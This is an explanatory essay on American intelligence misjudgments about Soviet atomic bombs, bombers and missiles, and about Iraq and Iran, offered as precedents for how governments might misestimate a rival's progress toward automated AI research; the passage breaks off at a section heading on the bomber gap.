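# Intelligence failures about rivals' secret weapons programmes as precedents for misjudging AI progress

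## What a government tries to estimate about a rival's secret programme

An intelligence estimate is an intelligence service's judgment about something it cannot observe directly. Analysts fill the gaps in their evidence with assumptions and commit to a conclusion. American agencies did this throughout the Cold War for Soviet bombs, bombers and missiles, and later for the weapons of Iraq and Iran. Enough of their papers are now public for historians to compare the conclusions with what the rival really had, and some of the differences are very large. These errors are relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because governments now watch one another's progress in it, and one of them may have to judge, from outside, whether a rival is close to AI systems that do the work of improving AI.

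Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, headed the CIA's estimating office from 1952 to 1967. In *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, Kent (1994) wrote, "Estimating is what you do when you do not know."

### Who writes an estimate

The most formal kind of estimate in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' agreed written judgment on one question, with any dissents recorded. NIEs began in the autumn of 1950. Earlier papers came from the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, according to the National Intelligence Council, which produces NIEs today, so the American misjudgment of the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 did not appear in an NIE. That office failed to foresee the North Korean invasion of June 1950, and a new CIA director broke it up.

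The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Iran* (2007), a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on that country's nuclear work, begins by describing how an NIE is produced. Usually a senior policymaker or congressional leader requests one. An officer of the National Intelligence Council circulates a paper that sets out the key questions, and one or more analysts write a draft. Representatives of the agencies then review the draft line by line and decide how much confidence to attach to each main judgment. Finally, the heads of the agencies approve it. The process normally takes at least several months.

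The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains that an agency that disagrees with a National Intelligence Estimate can put its view in the text or a footnote, though the conclusions officially belong to the director. The report also cites a 2004 internal review, which found that these estimates rarely contain new analysis because the drafters are usually the analysts whose earlier papers are being compiled. Agreement among many agencies can therefore reflect a single repeated opinion.

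The procedure also depends on the agencies' willingness to write together. According to officials in a Reuters story, which NDTV ran as *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* (2026), the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the council in 2025, and the council's output slowed. An ODNI official disputed the slowdown. A later version of the story, in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump* (2026), adds that the CIA has resumed co-authoring some assessments.

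### Evidence, assumption, judgment and confidence

Suppose country A's evidence is a satellite photograph of a new plant in country B, with a power line big enough for a small city and a ring of anti-aircraft guns. A's analysts cannot see inside, so they assume that B is enriching uranium there with machines of a type it bought abroad ten years ago. They judge that B will probably have enough uranium for one bomb in three years. Their confidence is low because the estimate depends on these assumptions. If B has built machines twice as good, it will need only eighteen months. The photograph would also look the same if the plant made aluminium, which takes a great deal of electricity too, and in that case it would produce no uranium for a bomb.

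The American rules keep these parts separate. In ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), assumptions are suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgments are conclusions that analysts draw from information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts must state it and explain what follows if it is false. In the 2007 Iran estimate, for example, the drafters declined to assume that Iran wanted nuclear weapons, but stated their assumption that its leadership's goals would stay much as they had been since 1989.

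Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and confidence is how solid the basis for that estimate is. Someone who has examined a coin closely can have high confidence that heads and tails are equally likely. ODNI gives the words of likelihood numerical ranges, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. It also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers would have to work out two kinds of doubt at once. In the 2007 estimate on Iran, analysts had judged "with moderate confidence" that Iran "probably" would be able to make enough uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. Senior officials found such sentences confusing, according to a National Intelligence University study.

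### Capability and intention

A government tries to estimate both a rival's capability, or what it could do, and its intention, or what it means to do. Photographs and intercepted signals can reveal a good deal about a factory but much less about a decision, and sometimes the rival has not yet made one. Kent drew this distinction in *Words of Estimative Probability*, looking back on an early estimate about a possible Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Soviet leaders may have made up their minds without the Americans knowing much about it, or they may not have decided yet, in which case no spy could have reported the answer.

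In the early Cold War, American intelligence agencies estimated Soviet capabilities and intentions separately and did neither well. Garthoff gives examples of both failures in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. In a memorandum of August 1950, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs it could use against the United States, when the Soviets had no stockpile of ready weapons. In December 1950 the agencies judged that Moscow might already have decided on general war, and they did not call a deliberate Soviet war unlikely until January 1952. Garthoff adds that analysts of the period almost never considered that Soviet plans were partly a response to American ones, so the rival's intentions could change in response to what the estimators' own government did.

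In its Iran estimate, ODNI had high confidence that Iran had the scientific, technical and industrial capacity to produce nuclear weapons eventually, but said it did not know whether Iran currently intended to develop them. It also warned that a ten-year outlook is better suited to estimating capabilities than intentions.

### When, how many, and whether

The best-known American errors concern three different questions. One was when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested their first in August 1949, years before most American analysts expected.

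In the later 1950s, US intelligence agencies knew that the Soviet Union was building bombers and missiles, and tried to estimate how many. From 1955 to 1957 they projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but Garthoff puts the real force at no more than 150, plus about 50 that served as tankers. Alarm over this "bomber gap" gave way to alarm over a "missile gap", which also turned out not to exist.

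In 2002, intelligence agencies had to estimate whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction at all. They judged that it had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Search teams found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion.

An estimate of a date or a number can be slightly wrong, and a careful estimate of when a rival will reach a milestone gives a range of dates. In 2007, US intelligence agencies judged that Iran could have enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb by late 2009 at the earliest. They thought that date very unlikely, though a hurried reader may well remember only that one. They considered 2010 to 2015 the probable period. The State Department's analysts thought 2013 was the earliest likely year, and all the agencies accepted that it might be later than 2015.

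Even a yes-or-no answer about whether a rival has a secret programme can depend heavily on what counts as a programme. The 2007 US estimate on Iran opens with the judgment that Tehran halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. President George W. Bush called the language "eye-popping", according to CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. A footnote limits "nuclear weapons programme" to weapon design and secret uranium work. Iran's declared enrichment, which could also lead to a bomb, continued.

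An overestimate places a rival's programme further along than it is, and an underestimate places it less far along. A predicted date that is too early is therefore an overestimate, as when an agency predicts a bomb for 1950 and it arrives in 1953. Garthoff finds that the same agencies made both kinds of error in the 1950s. At various times they underestimated Soviet ground forces, medium bombers and uranium production, and overestimated submarines, aircraft carriers and all-weather fighters. None of these errors had an important influence on policy, which is probably why so few people remember them.

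### The same questions about AI, and a fourth

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems, which includes writing the training code, choosing and running experiments, and reading the results. It ranges from an engineer using a coding assistant to a laboratory where no person takes part. Runaway AI self-improvement is automated AI research in which each gain makes the next one come faster, without more people or chips. Improvement is runaway if, for example, a laboratory's systems need a year to find improvements that double their own speed of research, then six months for the next doubling, then three. If every doubling takes a year because the remaining ideas are harder to find, the improvement is not runaway, even if the human staff have nothing left to do.

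A government assessing a rival's AI programme faces the same three questions. Whether there is a programme depends on the definition, as it did with Iran, because any developer whose engineers use AI to write code has already automated a little of its research. The question of when a weapon will be ready becomes when AI systems will be able to carry on the research without people. The question of how many weapons the rival can have becomes one of compute, the processing power for training and running AI systems, because a developer can copy a trained model easily but needs chips to run each copy.

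A rival may also be capable of something it does not intend to do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing along "other axes of progress", so a rival with the means to automate AI research may be putting its effort elsewhere. A government also can't establish a rival's capability from public products alone. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026), Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec points to Chinese models that are not publicly available and concludes that the real gap with the United States may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

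How fast a rival will progress afterwards is a much more important question for AI than it was for bombs. American analysts did project the growth of the Soviet atomic stockpile. In 1950 they expected 200 bombs by mid-1954, and within months they raised the figure to 245. But reactors and enrichment plants set that pace, and finishing one bomb did nothing to speed up the next. In automated AI research, a finished system can help develop its successors. Kent's unknowable cases were those in which the other side had yet to decide, but an AI rival may have made all its decisions and still not know how fast it will progress.

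In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think advanced AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. Once AI systems do about as much of this work as people, the total should grow far faster than it does now. They expect smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Their forecast is an extrapolation about technology in general, but a government could not wait for proof before asking whether a rival was about to build AI that would test it.

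Faster progress would give governments less time to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. Three months pass between the start of the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, believed the Americans would have taken a much riskier course if they had had only one day to decide.

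A National Intelligence Estimate usually takes several months to write. That is about as long as the whole American lead in AI on some measures, since comparisons in The Cipher Brief put open Chinese models three to seven months behind the best American ones. The 2002 estimate on Iraq took four weeks under intense pressure, and its errors are a reason not to rush. AI may help with the drafting. The CIA has already produced a report with no human author, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). It is less clear that AI would shorten the line-by-line bargaining between agencies.

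### Wrong estimates and bad ones

An estimate is wrong if events contradict it, and bad if analysts reasoned poorly given what they could have known. Fewer estimates are both wrong and bad than one might think.

A's analysts could credit the plant in country B with twice as many machines as it has, and each machine with half its true output. Both figures would be careless, but the errors would cancel and the estimated date would be exactly right. American estimates of Soviet missiles are a milder case. The first estimates, from 1954 to early 1957, put the first operational intercontinental missiles in 1960 or 1961, which Garthoff calls fairly close to the mark. After the first Soviet test flight and the Sputnik satellite, the agencies had more evidence, but they moved the date to 1958 or 1959, which was further from the truth.

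Well-reasoned estimates can still be wrong. If analysts use "likely" exactly as ODNI defines it, between a fifth and almost half of those judgments should fail, so a single failure is weak evidence of poor reasoning. Suppose a careful office is right 75 per cent of the time and a careless one 55 per cent, and a reader thinks either is equally likely to have written a particular estimate. If the estimate proves wrong, the chance that the careless office wrote it rises from 50 per cent to only about 64, because that office is wrong 1.8 times as often. After five independent wrong answers from the same office, the chance would be about 95 per cent. A long record can therefore help distinguish the two, but attention to method does not guarantee a good record. Kent's office prided itself on method, yet Scoblic's *Beacon and Warning* (2018) finds that its estimates were often wrong.

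Kent's most famous error shows how hard it can be to tell a badly reasoned estimate from an unlucky one. On 19 September 1962 the agencies issued an estimate that argued against the prospect of Soviet offensive missiles in Cuba. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disregarded his analysts and pressed for reconnaissance flights, which found the missiles. Donald Steury, who edited Kent's essays, ranks the estimate among the greatest blunders in the history of American intelligence. The estimate was certainly wrong, but the same photographs would have contradicted a well-reasoned estimate that gave the missiles one chance in five. McCone's success does not by itself prove that he had the better argument. Judging that requires looking at what each side knew and assumed in September, as Kent tried to do for his own side in 1964 in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*.

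Agencies that judge analysts only by whether their estimates prove right also encourage estimates too vague to be proved wrong. ODNI now instructs analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

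## Assuming the rival will repeat one's own path: the Soviet atomic test of 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Five days earlier the CIA had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. A common explanation for the mistake is mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will think, choose or build as one's own side did or would. The Americans measured the Soviet project against their own, which was the only finished bomb project in the world.

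Different errors can lead analysts to the same wrong date. Suppose country A took four years to build its first bomb. An analyst who assumes country B will also need four years because A did is mirror-imaging. An analyst who concludes that B can run only one reactor, because old geological surveys show only enough ore for one, is treating a scarce input as a ceiling, much as some people have since treated advanced chips as a ceiling on Chinese AI. An analyst who leaves a spy's report of a new mine in B unread, because spies are unreliable, is ignoring a kind of source. These errors need different remedies, since imagining how B might build a bomb differently from A will not correct an outdated survey.

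### The estimates from 1946 to 1949

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for estimating the date of the first Soviet atomic test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the office's judgments through the agency's own papers.

| Date of the estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
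| December 1947 | 1951 | Doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

Steury concludes that the projections became "more precise but less accurate". The earliest date in the 1946 range missed the test by about four months, while the single most probable date in the later papers missed it by almost four years. In July 1948 British intelligence forecast January 1951, which was closer than the later papers' date.

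In 1946 the American drafters described their ten-year forecast as educated guesswork at best. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told President Harry Truman that his analysts still had to rely on American, British and Canadian experience to project what they knew into the future. He also called a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 only "remotely possible".

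People disagree about how wrong the forecasts were partly because "having a bomb" could mean different things. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, points out that most forecasters of the 1940s left this vague. They might mean a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile, and people who said "five years" in 1945 could still say it in 1949. The 1946 drafters wrote of bringing a bomb "to the stage of production". By that standard 1953 was a fair forecast, since the Soviets began producing bombs in quantity only that year, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified papers on the test. But in July 1948 Hillenkoetter was plainly writing about the completion of the first bomb.

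### The American clock

The Soviets, like the Americans, made their first bomb from plutonium. Producing plutonium follows a fixed order. Scientists first build a small pilot reactor to prove they can sustain a chain reaction in uranium. Engineers then build much larger reactors to turn some of their uranium into plutonium, and they build a chemical plant to extract it.

The Americans started their pilot reactor on 2 December 1942 and tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, about thirty-one months later. In a report of 1 June 1947, American analysts judged that the Soviets had at best reached the pilot stage. They wrote that if the Soviets continued at the American pace, the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb was January 1950, thirty-one months after the report.

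The Soviet pilot reactor had in fact started up in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946, according to *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, a memoir by Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts. Adding the time the Americans took to get from their first reactor to their first bomb test gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test.

Steury concludes that American experience did not offer a valid timeline for the Soviet programme. These dates suggest instead that the last stretch of the timeline was sound, but that the analysts assumed it began later than it did. Some of the agreement is probably luck, since the Soviets had advantages and handicaps that the Americans had not had, and these may have roughly cancelled out.

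The late start also explains only part of the error. By 1949 most of the analysts thought that the Soviet pilot reactor had begun running in the middle or later part of 1947. On the American timeline, that would give a bomb in the first half of 1950, which accounts for their earliest date, about ten months after the test. Their most probable date was three years later than their earliest. Lowenhaupt explains that the engineers who ran his section liked to work out the minimum time for a job and then judge how far it would slip. They seem to have expected the Soviet project to slip by three years, and expecting a rival to be much slower than oneself is close to the opposite of mirror-imaging.

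Low opinions of Soviet industry were common. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how General Leslie Groves, who led the wartime programme that built the American bomb, the Manhattan Project, consulted the companies that had worked for him. In May 1945 an official of the chemical firm DuPont told him that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant in Moscow had let the machinery pound itself to death. In June, DuPont's president thought that the Soviets would need at least four or five years for a plant like the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State. The president of Westinghouse allowed three years for one kind of uranium separation plant if the Soviets had German help, and an executive of Union Carbide allowed at least ten for another kind. Groves gave a longer estimate than any of them when he told the Senate that November that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if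 they worked in complete secrecy.

Houghton's description of Groves's 20-year estimate as a "classic case of mirror-imaging" is only partly right. Houghton's reason is that Groves supposed the Soviets would have to do everything as the Americans had, and in 1948 Groves was still telling the public that a single American plant had required 12,000 construction drawings. But the Americans had finished their bomb in about three and a half years, so Groves must also have believed that the Soviets would take more than five times as long to do the same work.

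Mirror-imaging did mislead the analysts about the type of reactor. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a material that slows its neutrons, usually graphite or heavy water, and a graphite reactor tolerates far fewer impurities in its fuel. The Soviets were demanding materials pure enough for a graphite reactor, which should have been a strong hint that they were building one. But the Americans had learned to make very pure uranium and used it in both types. Lowenhaupt admits that he and his colleagues assumed the Soviets might do the same, so they drew no conclusion.

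Better information then misled US intelligence. The Joint Nuclear Energy Intelligence Committee's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), an estimate dated 1 July, reached the State Department's senior officials with a covering note from one of their staff. He described it as the first of these estimates to rest on reliable intelligence, including definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme. He added that if the Soviets used only heavy-water reactors, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. Nobody had picked up even a poor rumour of Soviet graphite good enough for a reactor.

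The Soviets did have a heavy-water programme, but the plutonium for their first bomb came from a graphite reactor. According to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, the scientific head of the Soviet project told Stalin in 1946 that they had chosen graphite because it was quicker. The Americans had also used graphite at Hanford, so analysts would have been right if they had assumed that the Soviets would copy the American reactor.

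### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The analysts might have dated the Soviet pilot reactor correctly, because they had an excellent source on a chemical that the Soviets needed for its fuel.

In December 1946 an engineer from Bitterfeld, a huge chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany, came forward in Berlin and reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. According to other reports by mid-January, the Soviets required 30 tons a month, and the plant had to distil the calcium to make it pure enough.

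Lowenhaupt's section then tried to find out why anyone would want so much calcium. American firms made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes. German industry had used a good deal more during the war, including about five tons a month to remove traces of gas from radio valves, so the quantity alone was not conclusive. The purity was much stronger evidence of an atomic use, because no ordinary German industry had needed calcium that pure by the ton. Manufacturers can use calcium to extract uranium metal from its compounds, but any boron in the calcium passes into the uranium, where it absorbs neutrons and can stop a reactor from working.

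In July 1947 the Americans learned where the calcium was going, when a source with access to the firm's records produced papers for three rail cars of it bound for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow. They already knew that Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for Germany's wartime atomic project, was working there. Later that year an American laboratory tested samples of the Bitterfeld calcium and found them pure enough for atomic use.

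A ton of calcium can make about two tons of uranium metal, so 30 tons of calcium a month implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. In their June 1947 report, the analysts took this as a sign that the Soviets were building two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts, equal to two Hanford reactors. But they estimated that the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves. They said this could not support such a project and decided that the Soviet programme was going badly.

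The two sets of evidence conflicted, and the analysts relied on the weaker one. Their ore figures depended on prewar geological surveys, made when uranium had few uses and prospectors had little reason to look for it. By 1946 the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals for which Western analysts had no direct evidence. The calcium figures were current and came from people inside the plant, and wartime aerial photographs of the works supported them. Lowenhaupt calls this choice "hubris". Nobody in his section considered that Soviet engineers might have ordered the calcium because they knew how much uranium they would have.

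Uranium was scarce in the Soviet Union. Gordin writes that the Americans and their partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply, and that the shortage significantly hampered the Soviets. The analysts' mistake was to treat this handicap as a limit. Even on their own figures, the limit was little guide to the date of a first bomb. They later estimated that two Hanford-type reactors would need 200 tons of uranium for their first load of fuel, and 514 tons of oxide contains more than 400 tons of uranium. A shortage would have restricted how many bombs the Soviets could build in later years much more than it delayed the first.

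The analysts' response to a higher ore estimate supports this. In July 1948 Hillenkoetter reported that Soviet reserves were larger than his analysts had thought. The analysts raised their estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could have by 1955 to at most 20 or 50, depending on when the first was ready, but they still put the most probable date for the first bomb in 1953. The covering note to the July 1949 estimate put Soviet stocks at 1,325 tons of oxide or more, and the date was still mid-1953. So the assumption about ore may explain why the analysts thought the programme was small, but they must have had other reasons for believing it was slow.

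The analysts would also have been wrong if they had taken the calcium at face value. The first Soviet production reactor had a power of only 100 megawatts, a fifth of the figure they had inferred from the calcium and rejected. Later reactors brought the total to perhaps 700 or 800 megawatts by the mid-1950s, so the calcium was a better indication of the programme's future capacity than of its existing capacity.

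The most useful clue about timing was a change to the impurity limits in the Soviet order to Bitterfeld. In November 1946 the Soviets sent limits that they had worked out from theory alone. In February 1947 they replaced them with more practical ones. Lowenhaupt learned years later that the new limits came from experience with the pilot reactor, which had started up in between. At the time, he and his colleagues attributed the change to a smaller experiment. If they had guessed correctly, the American timeline would have led them to predict a test in August 1949.

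### What the Soviets had that the Americans had lacked

The American timeline did not account for the help the Soviets got from their spies inside the Manhattan Project. The spies had passed on a good deal of the project's work, which Burr thinks saved the Soviets a year or two. The Office of Reports and Estimates still did not believe in 1950 that the Soviets had gained anything from this espionage. Groves knew more than most about the spying, but Gordin finds no sign that he took it into account.

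The Soviets could also read what the Americans had published, above all the official history of the bomb project that the US government released in 1945. Steury gives more weight to the knowledge that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had lacked when they began. That advantage is hard to quantify. Gordin observes that no country has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did, although every later one knew that it could be done. Knowing this may still have made up for some of the handicaps of a poorer country.

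The German scientists are easier to assess, because many of them later came west and described their work. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* says that the German project had not quite achieved a chain reaction by the end of the war, so Steury overstates when he says that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading atomic physicist, was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him. The Soviets mainly gained skill in making uranium metal from the German project, and they gave Riehl a Stalin Prize after the 1949 test. The Germans at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea, spent years on uranium enrichment methods that the Soviets mostly never used, and a former mine director's search for ore near Tashkent reportedly failed.

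The Soviets had also begun earlier than many Americans supposed. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports a study by two researchers at RAND, which did research for the US Air Force. They found that Soviet atomic work had begun at about the same time as the American effort and continued for most of the war. Their main source was Soviet scientific journals already in the Library of Congress. CIA analysts had also hoped to follow the programme through publications, but gave up when Soviet scientists stopped publishing anything useful on it. The older volumes could still have corrected the belief that the Soviets had started from nothing in 1945.

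Above all, Stalin was willing to spend whatever the project required. Groves concluded that the ruined Soviet economy could not support a nuclear industry under normal circumstances. Gordin argues that Stalin was not bound by normal circumstances. He could force resources into the bomb at the expense of a poor and hungry population, and take factories from the countries his army occupied.

### Explanations for the failure

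On 29 September 1949, within a week of Truman's announcement of the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure of conventional intelligence", by which he meant estimates of Soviet ore that relied entirely on prewar geology. He blamed the analysts rather than the collectors.

Steury largely agrees, though he blames a general failure to combine the evidence more than any single mistake. He suggests that analysts from the sciences were used to hard data and may have distrusted reports from spies. He also doubts that the office was paying enough attention. It wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Its staff were busy with the Berlin blockade, the Italian elections and the larger question of whether the Soviets meant to attack, which they mostly got right. More attention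 might have brought a fresh view, though the specialists who did follow the subject became less accurate over time.

Accounts differ on whether the analysts ignored Bitterfeld. Steury finds it incredible that they paid it so little attention, and Burr says that the office failed to consider it. Lowenhaupt, who was there, says that the calcium figures went into the estimates of 1948 and 1949 as fast as his section could compile them. By mid-1949 the Soviets had received 680 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 1,500 tons of uranium. The ore estimate allowed for 850 tons, or 1,320 at most. The analysts compromised between the two figures by assuming one large reactor of the Hanford type, with a heavy-water reactor as the alternative. Lowenhaupt's account is a memoir from 1973, and Steury could not find the papers behind it, but its details are hard to reconcile with the claim that the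 analysts ignored Bitterfeld. They seem to have read the reports carefully but given the ore figures precedence.

*The Nuclear Spies*, Houghton's 2019 book, compares this failure with the wartime effort to track Germany's atomic project. Groves ran that effort from a single office, and it established that Germany had no bomb. After the war, the government split the work among weak and quarrelsome agencies, and Houghton believes this is why they missed the Soviet bomb.

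None of the three reviewers in Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues' *Book Review Roundtable* accepts this. Timothy McDonnell points out that the Americans became sure about Germany only after their armies had captured its laboratories and scientists, which they could hardly do in the Soviet Union. Joshua Rovner argues that a central office would have helped only if someone in government had held a better estimate that failed to get through, and he finds no sign of one. A stronger chief might have made everyone more confident of the wrong date. Rovner's objection seems decisive, because the State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear work, all agreed to the estimate of July 1948.

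Rovner and Nancy Gallagher both blame the failure on the exclusion of independent scientists. Many physicists had lost their influence by calling for international control of atomic energy. Gallagher also argues that Groves and his allies manufactured a consensus about Soviet backwardness, because the prospect of a long American monopoly made it easier to reject cooperation with Moscow.

The physicists' record partly supports this view. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years, and in 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five. Both forecasts point to 1951, which is two years late but much closer than 1953. Other eminent scientists did no better than the CIA. Arthur Compton, who had directed the laboratory that built the first reactor, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Gallagher presents J. Robert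 Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, as someone who knew how quickly the Soviets could succeed. Yet in April 1948 Oppenheimer wrote that they would not have a bomb "for a long time to come", which he later called a bad guess. Many of the CIA's atomic analysts were themselves physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project.

Gordin notes that people with more access to American secrets tended to predict that the Soviet bomb would take longer. Groves knew how much of the known uranium the United States controlled and how much trouble the factories had been. Outsiders knew neither, and their estimates were more accurate. An outside physicist might therefore have improved the CIA's estimate, partly by knowing less about the American project.

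### Hillenkoetter's defence

On 17 October 1949 Hillenkoetter told the congressional committee on atomic energy, "I don't think we were taken by surprise", and described the mistake as "an error of a few months". The chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, then read out the most probable date from the CIA's own estimates, mid-1953. Another senator called it a very bad misjudgment.

Hillenkoetter was measuring from mid-1950, his earliest date, about ten months after the test. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a government that had prepared for the earliest date would have been ten months late instead of almost four years. According to the covering note of July 1949, military planners valued safety and so assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems fairly quickly.

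An earliest date is a claim that the event will not happen sooner. If analysts give mid-1953 as the most probable date and the bomb arrives in 1951, they may simply have been unlucky, because their estimate allowed for that. Hillenkoetter's analysts had allowed almost no chance of a bomb in 1949. His defence makes the error sound smaller, but it also shows that their whole range was wrong, since even the earliest date, which they had described to Truman as only remotely possible, was too late.

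### How air sampling detected the test

The Soviets did not announce their test. Their officials had been hinting since 1947 that there was no longer an atomic secret, so an announcement might not have convinced anyone. The Americans found out because they had begun to search the air for radioactive debris.

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, argued for constant monitoring of the upper atmosphere. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* recounts that he thought this might be the only way to discover a foreign test. That September the Army gave the task to its air force, and routine flights were under way by the spring of 1949. Lowenhaupt credits the early reports on the German scientists with encouraging the Air Force to start monitoring well before anyone expected a test.

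On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to trap radioactive dust. When it landed, technicians found that the filters were radioactive. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and all the earlier ones had had natural causes such as earthquakes. The Air Force sent up more aircraft to collect samples, which its contractor Tracerlab and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed separately. They found fission products, the fragments of split atoms. These decay at different known rates, so the scientists could tell from the proportions that remained that the explosion was recent.

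Other evidence supported this. The Americans warned the British that the air mass was heading north of Scotland, and British aircraft found more debris there. Without the warning they might have missed it, because their next routine flight was not due until 14 September. The US Navy found traces in rainwater from Alaska and Washington. Meteorologists traced the winds backwards and placed the explosion between 27 and 29 August. The debris also showed that the Soviets had used plutonium.

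On 20 September a panel of scientists that included Oppenheimer endorsed the finding. Truman made it public three days later, which added to the pressure for a large American arms build-up. Also on 20 September, the Office of Reports and Estimates issued a paper on Soviet atomic weapons that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb.

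## Preparing for the worst case: the bomber and missile gaps, 1955 to 1961

American intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. From 1955 to 1961 they made the opposite mistake about the bombers and missiles that could carry such bombs to the United States. They forecast hundreds that the Soviets never built or built years later. Garthoff partly blames worst-case estimating, in which analysts report the most threatening plausible figure as if it were the most likely one.

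Worst-case estimating means reporting the highest figure the evidence allows as the estimate. It differs from both honest uncertainty and prudent planning. Suppose country A's analysts have evidence that would fit anything from 20 to 400 missiles in country B, and they think 100 is the most likely number. Analysts who report all three figures are being honest about their uncertainty. A's defence minister may then prepare for 400, knowing it is unlikely, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than wasting money. This is prudent planning. But if the analysts report 400 as their estimate, they have decided for the minister how cautious to be, without telling him. He may even add a margin of his own and prepare for 600.

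According to Garthoff, American analysts sometimes leaned towards the most plausible worst case. They believed that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean spending more on defence than necessary. Nobody asked directly whether American policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, a question Garthoff thinks was for policymakers to answer.

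The wording of the estimates made the worst case hard to separate from the forecast. CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), a National Intelligence Estimate, defines "gross capabilities" as the probable maximum scale of attack. It also describes them as capabilities the Soviet Union "could acquire, and which we believe it is likely to acquire by 1959", but adds that this cannot be said with confidence. A planner could reasonably have read the figures as either a ceiling or a forecast.

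### The bombers over Moscow

The Bison was a four-engine Soviet jet bomber that seemed able to reach the United States. In 1955 the Soviets flew a number of them over Moscow while American air attachés watched.

According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the estimates of the 1950s, the Soviets seem to have flown the same 10 Bison bombers around the reviewing stand in Moscow in different formations, so the Americans thought they had seen at least 20. Analysts made the usual allowance for aircraft that an air force can't get into the air at the same time, and assumed that the Soviets might have up to 40. The 10 were probably the only Bisons in existence at the time.

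The analysts had therefore doubled the true number twice. If this account is right, a Soviet trick caused the first doubling. The second was a normal allowance for unseen aircraft, which was inappropriate here because a government showing off a new bomber will try to fly every one it has.

Accounts of the display differ. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan says that the attachés counted ten Bisons, then nine, then another nine. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many as these 28 existed. Kaplan adds that analysts suggested only years later that the same aircraft might have flown past twice, and that nobody has confirmed this.

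The trick, if there was one, explains only a small part of the bomber gap. In March 1956 the agencies estimated that the Soviets had about 40 Bisons in service, at most about 30 too many. They also counted about 35 Bears, heavy bombers with turboprop engines, though they called the evidence for the Bears tenuous. The large error was in their forecast of 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. According to Garthoff, their heavy bomber force never exceeded 150, so the forecast total of 700 was more than four times the size of the actual force.

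### From one factory to 700 bombers

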